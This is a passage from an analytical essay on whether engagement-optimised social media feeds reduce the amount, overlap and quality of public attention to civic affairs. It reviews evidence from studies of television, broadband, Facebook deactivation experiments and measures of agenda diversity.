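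### When every user is content

How one person directs their attention can greatly affect someone else. Watzl gives the example of an employer whose unconscious prejudice leads them to dwell on the weak parts of some applicants' CVs and the strong parts of others'. The first group suffers, and the employer may never notice. *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2022) argues that people owe it to others, as well as to themselves, to take care over attention.

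Suppose that everyone in a town uses a video app for exactly as long as they would choose on reflection. The company pays them fairly for their data and describes each of them accurately, so it is not capturing anyone's attention, extracting anything or misdescribing anyone. To save money, the council stops inspecting the flood wall and records the decision in its online minutes, which nobody reads. The residents are all content and unaware that their town has a serious problem.

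Castro and Pham's comparison with a market in votes helps explain the harm. If voters could sell their votes, every buyer and seller might be happy with the trade, but it would still be objectionable because elections would no longer serve their purpose. Participants' satisfaction and full payment don't justify a market that damages an institution everyone relies on.

The comparison is imperfect because the law gives each citizen a vote for a public purpose, but nobody has set aside an evening for residents to read meeting minutes. If residents owe the town any attention, the duty is loose, and most could meet it by taking turns. The flood wall case therefore shows only that the town can lose something important while each resident's attention goes where he or she wants it to go. It doesn't show that any resident acted wrongly.

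Whether the town loses more than the sum of its residents' losses depends on which losses we add up. In the earlier example, a bad contract would cost 1,000 households £200 each, and each of the first 50 households to follow the matter raises the chance of stopping it by 2 percentage points. If an app captures one evening, worth £20, from each of 900 households that would never have followed the contract, they lose £18,000 between them, but the public loses nothing because 50 households are still following it. If the app instead captures the evenings of 10 of those 50 households, they lose £200 between them, but the chance of stopping the contract falls to 80 percent, which costs the town £40,000 on average.

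Counting captured evenings would therefore rank the two cases wrongly. The public loss of £40,000 still falls on individuals, at £40 a household, so we need not suppose that the town suffers separately from its residents. But most of the people who pay did not lose an evening, and the size of their loss depends on whose attention the app captured.

People also direct one another's attention. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) gives the example of two people talking, one of whom keeps staring at something until the other turns to look. A resident who reads the minutes and mentions them at the school gate may lead several others to read them, so if that resident stops reading, the town can lose more than one person's attention.

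The same paper proposes a Pigouvian tax on attention capture, which would make companies pay for harm they do to others. Economists call such side effects externalities, and Loewenstein and Wojtowicz list "attentional externalities" among the effects of digital technology that need more research. A tax might discourage capture in general, but a flat charge on captured hours would collect 90 times as much for the 900 harmless evenings as for the 10 that cost the town £40,000.

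Defenders of the two older complaints can also try to explain the flood wall. On the extraction view, a town's shared attention is like a fishery that the app has depleted. But the residents' evenings were their own to use as they liked. The company paid them fairly for what it took, and paying them more would not get anyone to read the minutes.

The abstraction view does better here. Farrell and colleagues note that market prices may leave out carbon emissions, and a feed that adds up individual preferences similarly leaves out the value of having somebody watch the council. This may well explain why the feed doesn't show anyone the minutes, but the cause of a harm is different from the harm itself. Emissions damage the climate whether or not anyone has priced them, and the wall is just as unsafe whether people missed the minutes because of a missing term in a formula or a printing error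 in the local paper.

A carbon tax can correct a price, and engineers could similarly add a term for public importance to a ranking score, but somebody would have to decide what is important. If Dobbe and colleagues are right that formal methods alone can't settle such questions, the residents would need to deliberate about them, which would take some of the attention they already lack. They could leave the decision to the company. But in the University of Oslo's *Big Tech's power in the attention economy is a challenge to democracy*, Watzl objects to private companies' control of the arenas where people interact, an objection that would apply even to a company that chose well.

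The flood wall example also shows that the public loss can occur without capture. A feed can harm deliberation by capturing the attention of people who would have watched the council, or by offering them something they sincerely prefer. Optional time limits would help only in the first case, because residents who are content with the feed would have no reason to set them.

The claim that such a loss is possible is, again, conceptual. Whether any real town has suffered one depends on facts the example leaves out, above all what the residents would have done without the app.

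Castro and Pham also make the factual claim that personalised media erode the shared experience that deliberation needs. Their example is Google Maps, which at the time showed Crimea as disputed territory to British users, as part of Ukraine to Ukrainians and as part of Russia to Russians. Such differences could make it harder for people to argue about the same border. But the example doesn't show how often personalisation has that effect, or whether people would otherwise have looked at the same map.

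## Whether time lost to feeds is lost to public affairs

The argument's fifth claim is that engagement-optimised systems are taking attention away from public deliberation. Of the three requirements (amount, overlap and quality), amount is the easiest to measure. An hour on a video app replaces an hour of something else, but that could be reading council minutes, watching a television drama or sleeping.

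Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether feeds take time away from public affairs, because people who find politics boring may watch more videos for that reason. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing similar places that a new medium reached at different times, for reasons unrelated to their politics. They can also pay randomly chosen people to give up an app and compare them with others who keep it.

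### Television and turnout

Television reached some American cities more than ten years before others. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these differences in timing to estimate television's effect on voting. The order wasn't random, since stations opened first in large, rich cities, but two interruptions had nothing to do with voters. The government banned new stations during the Second World War to save materials, and the broadcasting regulator froze new licences from 1948 to 1952 while it worked out how to prevent interference between stations.

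Suppose, using invented figures, that two similar counties both had a turnout of 40 percent in 1946. One got television in 1949, and the other had to wait until 1953 because of the freeze. By 1950 turnout had risen to 43 percent in the county without television but only to 41 percent in the county with it. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated loss of two points from television, and removes the effect of anything that influenced both counties equally, such as a popular president. The estimate is right only if turnout would have changed by the same amount in both counties without television.

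That assumption would fail if big cities were changing in other ways at the time. Gentzkow therefore also compared rural counties with one another. Chicago's stations reached Newton County, Indiana, which had 27 people per square mile and no urban population, but similar counties further from a big city got television later.

Gentzkow estimates that television reduced turnout in an average county by 2 percent per decade in off-year elections, those without a presidential race. That would explain about half of the fall in off-year turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years would explain about a quarter of the decline, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

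Television offered much better entertainment than most homes had had before, and less political information than newspapers or radio. When it arrived, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio. In a national survey from 1952, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. This evidence is weaker than the turnout evidence because it compares different places in a single year. But the effect on turnout was also largest in off-years, when the races were local and television covered them least.

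Evidence on newspapers fits this explanation. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) found that the first daily paper in a market raised turnout, while a second or third added much less. The effect on presidential turnout shrank once people had radio and television, but the effect on congressional turnout stayed about the same.

But television's effect on politics depends on more than hours of viewing. Bühler, an economist at LMU Munich, studied a roll-out in which some districts got public television and others got private television. Turnout fell only in the districts with public television. Politicians from the private-television districts were more likely to speak and act for their constituents in parliament, which suggests that private stations broadcast something that helped voters hold their politicians to account.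 If so, the harm came from what television showed and failed to show, and two media that take up the same number of hours could affect politics quite differently.

Berlusconi's Italian television network, Mediaset, carried only entertainment and reached different parts of the country at different times in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access to it gave his party more support in 1994, when he first stood as a candidate. The difference lasted for five elections. An earlier draft, *Voting Alone* (2013), estimated the difference between municipalities with early and late access at between 1 and 2 percentage points, and also used the fact that terrain happened to block the signal in some places.

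People who had Mediaset as children were less civic-minded and less cognitively sophisticated as adults, which Durante and colleagues offer as a possible explanation of the votes for Berlusconi. This finding bears more directly on deliberation than the votes do, because voting for Berlusconi is not in itself a failure to pay attention. Children who grew up with these channels may have missed something that they didn't pick up later, and no study that follows adults for a few weeks could detect such a loss.

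### Broadband

Studies of broadband rely on similar accidents. Nobody had chosen the sites of Germany's telephone exchanges with the internet in mind, but homes more than about four kilometres from an exchange could not at first get broadband through the existing copper wires. Falck, Gold and Heblich, in *E-lections* (2014), compared places on either side of that limit and found that broadband reduced turnout.

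Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti found in *Internet and Politics* (2019) that broadband lowered turnout in British local elections, especially among younger and less educated people. They think it drew people away from radio and newspapers, which carried more news. They also found some evidence that councils in areas with more broadband spent less, particularly on services for less educated residents. This resembles the cycle Habermas describes, in which parties neglect poorer citizens because they don't vote.

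But the effect may not last. In *Politics 2.0* (2018), Campante, Durante and Sobbrio found that broadband at first reduced turnout in Italian parliamentary elections. The effect reversed in 2013, when the Five Star Movement, a protest party that had organised largely online, first ran for parliament and brought back people who had drifted away from politics.

All three studies measure access to the internet as a whole, mostly in years before people spent much time on ranked feeds. They show that a new source of entertainment can reduce voting and that politicians can adapt to it. Determining whether feeds have the same effect requires separate evidence.

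### Paying people to leave Facebook

No regulator has delayed the arrival of feeds in some counties and not others, so economists have studied their effects by paying people to stop using them. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large experiment of this kind, on American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers write in LSE Business Review that they recruited 1,600 users and offered a randomly chosen group $102 each to stay off Facebook for four weeks. They checked the accounts regularly, and 90 percent of the group stayed off throughout.

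People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported spending 8 fewer minutes a day on the news, a fall of 15 percent, and did worse than the control group on a news quiz. They also became less polarised in their views on current issues, and slightly happier.

If Facebook had mainly been displacing news, people who gave it up should have followed the news more. They did not, which counts against the view that feeds take time away from public affairs.

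A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election gave a similar result. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been using the app for more than 15 minutes a day. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before election day. The others could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only, so both groups left the app and differed only in how long they stayed away. Over the other five weeks, the share of people using the app on a given day was about 83 percent lower in the first group.

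Some participants let the researchers track the apps on their phones. The control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who gave it up spent about 8 more minutes on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. The remaining 32 minutes or so went to other apps and to activities the researchers couldn't observe. People who gave up Instagram, which had taken 16 minutes a day, spent about half of that time on other social apps and almost none of it on news apps.

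Both groups also said they got political information slightly less often, about 25 times a week instead of 26. They reported getting less of it from online news outlets and television news, which they had not been asked to give up. One explanation Allcott and colleagues suggest is that people had been getting much of these outlets' news through Facebook or Instagram.

Leaving Facebook lowered people's scores on a test of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they also seemed slightly better at telling true stories from false ones circulating at the time, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots,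 although this result missed the significance threshold set in advance. The overall effect on political knowledge was close to zero because the two results partly offset each other.

The researchers checked turnout against official voting records and found no effect from leaving either app. They could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. But an index of other political activity fell, mostly because people signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics. Part of this decline was to be expected, because people who had left Facebook couldn't post on it.

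The fall in polarisation seen in 2018 did not clearly recur. Leaving Facebook had then brought people's positions on issues closer together by 0.10 standard deviations, but in 2020 the researchers could rule out an effect even half that size. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant. For comparison, it has grown in the United States by an average of 0.021 a year since 1978. A presidential campaign reaches people through so many channels that losing one may make little difference.

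Meta paid for the 2020 study and some of its employees worked on it, but it could not block publication, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. The selection of participants is a bigger worry, because fewer than one in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted their results to resemble Facebook's users on traits such as party and education. But everyone in the sample was willing to give up Facebook for $150, which weighting cannot fully correct for, and the people who would have refused may be the ones whose attention it holds most.

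The experiment also lasted only five weeks. If television lowered turnout by 2 percent over a decade at an even rate, its effect over five weeks would have been about 0.02 percent. An experiment that can only rule out changes above 1.6 points would have missed it. The null result on turnout is therefore good evidence that Facebook had no large, quick effect on voting, but almost no evidence about whether it had a slow one.

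### How a feed can displace news and deliver it

A feed displaces news when people would otherwise have spent the time on a newspaper or a bulletin, but it can also show the same people, on the same evening, a news story they wouldn't have looked for.

Suppose a resident spends an hour a day on Facebook, including 12 minutes on news that friends have shared. Without Facebook, she would spend 4 minutes reading the local paper and the rest watching television. If she left Facebook, she would get 8 minutes less news a day, the same as the average in the 2018 experiment. The difference would also be 8 minutes if Facebook delivered 30 minutes of news and displaced 22. The experiments measure only this difference, so Facebook may still displace a good deal of news, as long as it delivers more.

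That difference depends on what the company decides to show. *Social News and Civic Engagement* describes a ranking test that Facebook ran during the 2012 election, in which users who saw more political content shared by friends were slightly more likely to say they had voted. A feed that replaced those posts with dance videos could keep people for just as long and show them far less about politics. The results from 2018 and 2020 therefore apply to Facebook as it was then, and may not apply to an app that fills its feed with strangers' videos. Leaving Instagram had much smaller effects, which shows how much two apps from one company can differ.

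The news tests also did not measure whether people knew what their own council was doing. The 2020 questions came from widely circulated stories, which is sensible for a national quiz but leaves out local affairs, where television did most of its damage. People whose feeds kept them well informed about the Supreme Court could pass the test even if they had lost track of the local flood wall.

A deeper problem with inferring an app's effect on a public from one person's departure is that everyone else still has the app. When one resident deletes it, her friends still discuss the high street there and the council still posts its notices there, so she misses them. Her news knowledge falls because the town has already moved its conversation onto the app. If the town had never had the app, the local paper might have kept more of its readers and still be sending a reporter to council meetings.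 Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such effects.

The television studies come closer than the feed experiments to measuring effects on whole communities, because whole counties got television at about the same time and newspapers and voters had years to adjust. But they don't test feeds, so neither kind of study can show how feeds affect a whole town.

The Facebook users in these experiments do not seem likely to follow public affairs more if they put down their phones. There is good evidence from television, and some from broadband, for a slower form of displacement, in which better entertainment gradually draws a community away from its local news. It is reasonable to suspect that feeds have a similar effect, since they compete for the same evening hours. But nobody has shown this, and Italy's experience with broadband is a reason not to assume the effect would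 be permanent.

None of these studies isolates the effect of engagement ranking either. Someone who leaves Facebook gives up the ranked feed along with groups, event invitations and birthday reminders. Even a clear finding that leaving Facebook increased people's attention to public affairs would not have shown that the ranking had been reducing it.

### Whether people can still concentrate

Feeds might also make people worse at sustaining attention, which would leave less of it for public affairs. Someone who can't get through a four-page consultation document will not respond to it, even if she has the time.

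The best evidence on this comes from a trial by Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves mental health, subjective well-being, and sustained attention*. The 467 participants installed an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still make calls, send texts and go online on a computer. One group had the block first and the other later, so the researchers could compare people with and without it over the same period.

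Participants became better at a computer task that tests whether they can keep their mind on something dull. The improvement was about what the researchers would expect if participants were ten years younger. Participants also spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing people in person, which partly explained the benefits.

Because participants were randomly assigned to have the block first or later, the trial supports a causal claim about the mobile internet. It can't isolate the effect of feeds, since the block also removed maps, email and news sites. Participants knew when they were blocked and had volunteered for a trial that many people would refuse, and many did not keep the block running for the full two weeks. The researchers did not test whether anyone read more about politics afterwards. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people had more free time but followed the news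 less, so we can't assume that people who concentrate better would pay more attention to public affairs.

Research on short videos examines a more specific product but provides weaker evidence about cause. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with about 98,000 participants. People who used short-video apps more heavily tended to do worse on measures of attention. The average correlation was −0.38, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. That is fairly strong for this kind of research, though differences in video use would account for only about 14 percent of the variation in attention.

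The correlation may arise because watching short videos weakens concentration, because people who concentrate poorly prefer short videos, or because something else, such as lack of sleep, causes both. Some of the studies also measure use with addiction questionnaires, which ask whether people have trouble stopping. These questionnaires partly measure poor self-control, so a link with poor attention is almost guaranteed. A trial that blocked only short-video apps and then tested how well people could follow a long argument about a public question would be far more informative than another survey.

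### News avoidance

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed 48 countries and territories, found that 40 percent of respondents said they sometimes or often deliberately avoided the news, compared with 29 percent in 2017. The most common reason was that news worsened their mood, and many also said the amount of it wore them out.

Feeds could have contributed to this. A ranking formula that rewards angry replies will tend to select the stories most likely to upset people, and a feed shows them all day. But there were also wars, a pandemic and bitter elections in the same years, and the survey can't separate their effects from those of feeds. People who say they avoid the news may still see plenty of it. In the same survey, 54 percent of Americans said they had got news from social media and video platforms in the past week, slightly more than had got it from television.

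News avoidance may help explain why giving up Facebook left people knowing less. Someone who finds the news depressing, and sees it mainly because it appears between her friends' photographs, has no reason to look for it after she deletes the app. She spends the hour she gets back on something more cheerful and no longer sees headlines by accident.

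## Whether the public still attends to the same things

Two neighbours may each spend ten minutes a day on public affairs and never read about the same problem. The experiments on time measure how much news people follow, not whether they follow the same news, so overlap, the second requirement, needs separate evidence.

### Measuring the public agenda

The public agenda is the set of issues the public considers important at a given time. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has asked Americans this for decades, and Ipsos asks about a thousand British adults a similar question every month. Other researchers count posts, searches or page views. A survey gives every respondent equal weight, but it records what people think is important, which may differ from what they read about. Counts record what people did, but they give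 someone who shares 200 posts 200 times the weight of someone who shares one.

Either method produces a list of issues with a share of attention for each. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda*, reduce the list to one figure, the effective number of issues. They first calculate the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly over more issues, and then raise 2 to that power:

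entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

effective number of issues = 2^entropy

Suppose half of a town's attention to local affairs goes to the high street, 30 percent to school places and 20 percent to the flood wall. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.485, so the effective number of issues is 2 to the power of 1.485, or about 2.8. The town's attention is as divided as it would be among 2.8 equal issues, rather than three, because the high street gets more than an equal share. If five issues each got 20 percent, the entropy would be 2.322 and the effective number would be 5.

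### Same totals, different publics

The effective number describes total attention, not how individuals contribute to it, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean that residents share a common focus. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 residents spends 100 minutes a month on local affairs. If they are all generalists, each might spend 50 minutes on the high street, 30 on schools and 20 on the flood wall. If they are all specialists, 500 might follow only the high street, 300 only schools and 200 only the flood wall, which gives the same totals.

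| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Total minutes on the high street | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total minutes on schools | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total minutes on the flood wall | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Effective issues, whole town | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Effective issues, each resident | 2.8 | 1 |
| Chance that two residents follow a common issue | 100% | 38% |

The 38 percent is the chance that two residents picked at random both follow the high street (0.5 × 0.5), both follow the schools (0.3 × 0.3) or both follow the flood wall (0.2 × 0.2).

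Breadth within persons is the range of issues each individual follows, and overlap between persons is how far different people follow the same issues. A change in either can change the town's effective number of issues. If that number rose from 2.8 to 5, the residents might all have started following more issues, or they might have split into smaller groups with fewer issues in common. Only data that track individuals can show which happened.

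The two hundred specialists who each give the flood wall 100 minutes probably understand it better than anyone in the other town. But when they find a crack, most of the people they try to tell will know nothing about the wall.

The most-important-problem question doesn't solve this difficulty, because each respondent usually gives one answer. The generalists could follow all three issues, disagree about which matters most, and split 50, 30 and 20 percent in a poll, exactly as the specialists would.

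The effective number also depends on the period measured. In the earlier example of ten local issues, if all residents switch to a new issue together every month, the effective number is 1 in any month but 10 over ten months. It would also be 10 over ten months if residents were permanently divided among the ten issues, although their attention would overlap far less.

### The American agenda

In 1972, 28 percent of Americans named defence as the country's most important problem, making it the most common answer. In 2019 the most common answer was the workings of government, at 15.6 percent. *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* (Wagner, 2023) reports these figures and an entropy measure for 1955 to 2020, which has generally risen since the mid-to-late 1980s.

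Edy and Meirick (2019), in *A Nation Fragmented*, examined the years from 1975 to 2014 and likewise found less agreement than in the heyday of broadcast news. As Camargo and colleagues summarise the work, the agenda became more diverse, but the time individual issues stayed on it changed little.

A divided agenda may make it harder for the public to get a response from government. Wagner cites evidence from Edy and Meirick that Congress became less responsive to the public's priorities as those priorities grew more diverse. That would fit the earlier example of a council that acts only when 300 residents press it on the same issue. Meirick and Edy later found in *Beyond polarization and priming* (2022) that Americans trusted their government less when the agenda was more diverse. The diversity could cause the distrust or result from it, since people whom the government has disappointed in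 different ways will name different problems.

But some of the added diversity may be healthy. Meirick and Edy (*Consensus without focus*, 2019) point out that news can make people share concerns about problems they have never experienced. If childless residents start to worry about school places, the agenda broadens and the residents have more in common. The national trend is therefore good evidence that Americans agree less about what matters *most*, but weaker evidence that they no longer follow the same issues.

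A public could also keep a short list of issues but divide it by party, so that each side discusses only its own half. This seems not to have happened in the United States. The GDELT Project's *Public "agendamelding" In The United States* describes a study that combined Gallup surveys with online news from 2015 to 2020 and found that audiences of different ideologies had broadly similar agendas. However, the study covered only the five most popular issues, including immigration and health care, and these are the issues that people on both sides are most likely to mention.

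### Britain and Germany

In Britain, the effective number of issues in the Ipsos polls rose slowly from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. Camargo and colleagues kept the list of possible issues nearly constant, so the rise doesn't simply reflect pollsters adding categories. In Germany, the number rose from 9 in 2010 to about 12 in 2014, then dropped steeply in 2015, when large numbers of refugees arrived and migration became the dominant issue. Many Germans had been using Facebook for years by then, and they still turned to the same issue.

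Camargo and colleagues also measured how much the agenda changed from one survey to the next. Their formula gives much more weight to a sudden large shift, such as the jump in concern about terrorism after September 11, 2001, than to many small ones. They found no lasting trend in either the British or the German polls. Both publics divided their concern among more issues for much of the period, but they did not switch between issues any more abruptly.

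### Faster turnover

Individual topics pass more quickly than they used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) examined the 50 most-used hashtags on Twitter in every hour from 2013 to 2016, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags appeared in the top 50, each for an average of 17.5 hours (50 places × 24 hours × 365 days, divided by 25,031). By 2016 the number had grown to 36,703 and the average had fallen to 11.9 hours, a drop of about a third.

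Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that popular hashtags peaked at about the same level in 2016 as in 2013, but rose and faded faster. They found the same acceleration in phrases from a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions. They found almost none in visits to Wikipedia articles or citations of scientific papers, perhaps because people use these to learn about a subject rather than to see what is popular that day.

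But a hashtag is much narrower than an issue. A year-long argument about health care might produce forty hashtags, each lasting half a day, while health care stays near the top of every poll. This would reconcile the hashtag results with the steadier survey results. Faster turnover also need not reduce overlap, since people can change topics quickly and still follow the same ones at the same time.

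Shorter bursts of public attention could affect its quality. In Karl Deutsch's broad sense, attending to a problem takes much longer than noticing it. A council takes months to consult on a street, so twelve hours of outrage will end long before it asks for comments. Whether this harms deliberation depends on whether people return to the subject, which hashtag counts can't show.

### Who takes part

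Changes in total attention can also mislead because the people being counted change. Suppose 100 users of a platform post about the war in Ukraine and no other foreign war. A war then breaks out elsewhere, and 100 people who have never posted about a war begin to post about the new one. Ukraine's share of war posts drops from 100 percent to 50 percent, although nobody has stopped following Ukraine.

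To separate such cases, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026). They sorted 91 million English-language posts by subject and traced 645.5 million reposts of them over four periods of about three months, two before and two after the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States broke out on 28 February 2026.

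Among users who regularly reposted about wars, the group that concentrated on the Iran conflict grew more than tenfold. Nearly half of those who had concentrated on Ukraine switched directly to Iran, while those who had concentrated on Israel and Palestine more often kept that focus or combined it with Iran. But many others in the Iran group had previously reposted little or nothing about any of these wars, and some earlier participants dropped out. So the apparent shift in the public's attention was partly a change in who was taking part.

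Users who reposted more about Iran generally reposted more about other subjects too, so the new conflict did not simply use up a fixed supply of attention. Iran's share of reposts, however, could rise only if another share fell. On average, Iran's share of a user's reposts rose by 2.2 percentage points when the conflict began, while the share for politics other than the three wars fell by 3.9 points and the share for non-political posts rose by 1.5 points. The war mostly displaced other politics, a category that includes nearly all domestic affairs, and that category's share did not recover in the following three months.

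Most users changed their habits less than the totals suggest. Among those with an established interest in Ukraine, 86 percent changed their mix of subjects more when the conflict began than they had over the previous two periods. The figure was 78 percent for those interested in Israel and Palestine, but only 43 percent for all users. Users who already followed wars accounted for most of the change, and they were also the most likely to move back towards their old mix by the summer.

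The study also has some evidence on overlap between people. Before the outbreak, 94 percent of the repost links from users who concentrated on Israel and Palestine went to others with the same focus. In the next three months the figure fell to 63 percent, then recovered to 88. Kalashi and colleagues suggest that a major event may temporarily connect audiences that were largely separate. But part of the fall probably came from how links were classified. If a user kept reposting a friend who took up the Iran conflict, that link would now count as one between different groups.

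Reposting is only a small part of attention. Someone who read about the war every morning but reposted nothing would not appear in these figures, and Bluesky's users are not a cross-section of any country. The platform is still useful to study because no single ranking system controls what everyone sees. Users can read posts in chronological order or choose among feeds that other people have built. Attention still shifted quickly and unevenly there, so it can do so without one company ranking everyone's posts by predicted engagement.

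People can attend to the same issue without belonging to a group devoted to it. In *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics*, Smith, Gilsbach and colleagues (2026) identified 150 lasting audiences on Twitter from the accounts that a panel of American voters followed, then measured how much those accounts posted about the 2020 election and Black Lives Matter. Audiences built around everyday interests had the most even political mix. An issue that reaches a sports audience can therefore reach people who would never join the same political group. But the accounts most central to an audience posted least about the two issues, especially where local news had brought the audience together, so issues may often not reach people this way.

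### Deliberate diversion

Some governments and politicians change the subject on purpose, as feeds may do by accident. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of one Chinese district. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. The workers mostly avoided arguing with the government's critics, contrary to what many observers had assumed. They praised the country, its history or the Communist Party, in bursts that often coincided with a risk of protest. King and colleagues estimated that the government produced 448 million such posts a year. The timing and content of the posts are good evidence of a strategy of distraction, but they don't show how many readers it distracted.

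In *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion in the age of social media*, Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) looked for a similar pattern in Donald Trump's first two years as president. When the *New York Times* and ABC News gave more coverage to Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, Trump tweeted more about subjects such as jobs, China and immigration. Less coverage of Mueller followed these increases in tweets. The pattern did not appear for topics that posed no political risk to Trump, such as Brexit. These results fit deliberate diversion, but the data can't establish what Trump intended, and some unmeasured event could have affected both the tweets and the news.

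A successful diversion may leave the effective number of issues unchanged. If everyone in the town stops talking about the flood wall and starts talking about the mayor's new dog, the town still has one shared topic and complete overlap, but people are no longer discussing the issue they need to discuss. Measures of focus therefore have to be read alongside evidence of which issues people follow.

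A ranking formula would affect the public agenda through a general tendency to favour subjects that draw replies and viewing time, rather than by targeting a particular issue. This tendency could keep a dull but urgent issue out of public view as thoroughly as a propaganda office could, even if nobody intended it. It would also be harder to detect than propaganda, because there would be no burst of posts at a suspicious moment and no emails to leak.

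### What might explain the trend

The timing counts against engagement ranking as the main cause of a more divided agenda. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, agenda diversity had been rising for about twenty years in America and since the early 1990s in the British polls. Camargo and colleagues also analysed *The Times* and *Der Spiegel*, where the effective number of issues grew from about 1955 to the mid-1990s and then slowly declined. Feeds may have added to the trend in surveys after 2006, but Wagner fits a single straight line to the whole period from 1955 and doesn't test whether the rise became steeper.

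More channels are a better-supported explanation. A 1977 study that Wagner cites found more diverse agendas in American communities with more newspapers. Wagner's experiment, with 433 participants in February 2021, tested whether choice itself has this effect. Some participants could choose which news to read, while others had to read what they were given, much as viewers of an evening bulletin once sat through one item to reach the next. Those who chose named a more diverse set of problems. They resembled a control group that received no news from the experiment, which suggests that ordinary media use already works much like free choice. The difference appeared even though the pandemic had recently brought Americans closer to agreement on their main problem than at any time in a decade.

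Participants in that experiment chose stories themselves, without a ranking formula. The residents of a town could therefore come to follow fewer of the same stories through choices that each of them would make again on reflection. Rising education may also have contributed, as McCombs and Zhu proposed in 1995, because people who know about more issues have more to choose from.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the faster turnover of topics to engagement-optimised feeds. Turnover was already speeding up in books and films long before feeds existed, and Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until early 2016, when most of the measured change in hashtags had already occurred. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the acceleration with a model in which a topic grows as people imitate one another, then fades as they tire of it and newer topics compete for their attention.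 When they raised only the rate at which people produce and consume content, topics rose and fell faster but peaked at the same height, as in the data. The model reproduces the pattern without ranking, so ranking isn't needed to explain it, though a feed that led people to produce and consume more could still have contributed.

Ranking could reduce or increase the overlap in what people see. A formula that predicts each person's reactions will show the parking enthusiast more parking and her neighbour more football, which reduces overlap. But *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small fraction of posts receives most of the engagement. If ranking strengthens that inequality, which the paper treats as possible but unproven, it could give millions of people the same few posts to talk about.

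Studies of actual users disagree too. Ana Sofía Cardenal, Carol Galais and Sílvia Majó-Vázquez combined a survey in Spain with records of people's web browsing. People who relied on Facebook to reach the news were less likely to name the problems that the wider public considered most important. They mentioned unemployment and corruption less often, according to UOC (2019), the Catalan university where Cardenal worked. But a project in Catalonia found that people who consumed more online news named more issues and also shared more of the common agenda, according to conference notes on snurb.info. This would be expected if each person followed a wider range of issues. Both results are correlations, and people with unusual concerns may prefer to get their news online.

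An experiment on X found that its ranked feed changed users' policy priorities, but such a change can bring people's agendas closer together or move them apart. To measure the effect on overlap, researchers would need to randomly assign whole communities to ranked or chronological feeds, then compare what pairs of neighbours had seen. National surveys can't substitute for this, because a feed may increase overlap across a country while reducing it within a town. For example, millions of people might watch the same outburst from a congressional hearing while no two residents of the same street read about their own council that evening.

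## What experiments on feeds show about opinion and hostility

The third requirement of deliberation is quality, which means that people weigh reasons, including their opponents'. Neighbours who all follow the same question may still only insult one another about it. Researchers who experiment on feeds seldom measure quality directly. They usually change what randomly chosen people see, then ask about their political opinions and their feelings towards the other side. The answers are relevant because people who despise their opponents are unlikely to listen to them, but feelings can improve without anyone hearing a new reason.

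Researchers often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates her own side 75 and the other side 30 has a gap of 45 degrees.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The partnership between Meta and outside academics that ran the 2020 deactivation study also ran several feed experiments. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers altered the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part, and surveyed them before and after the presidential election.

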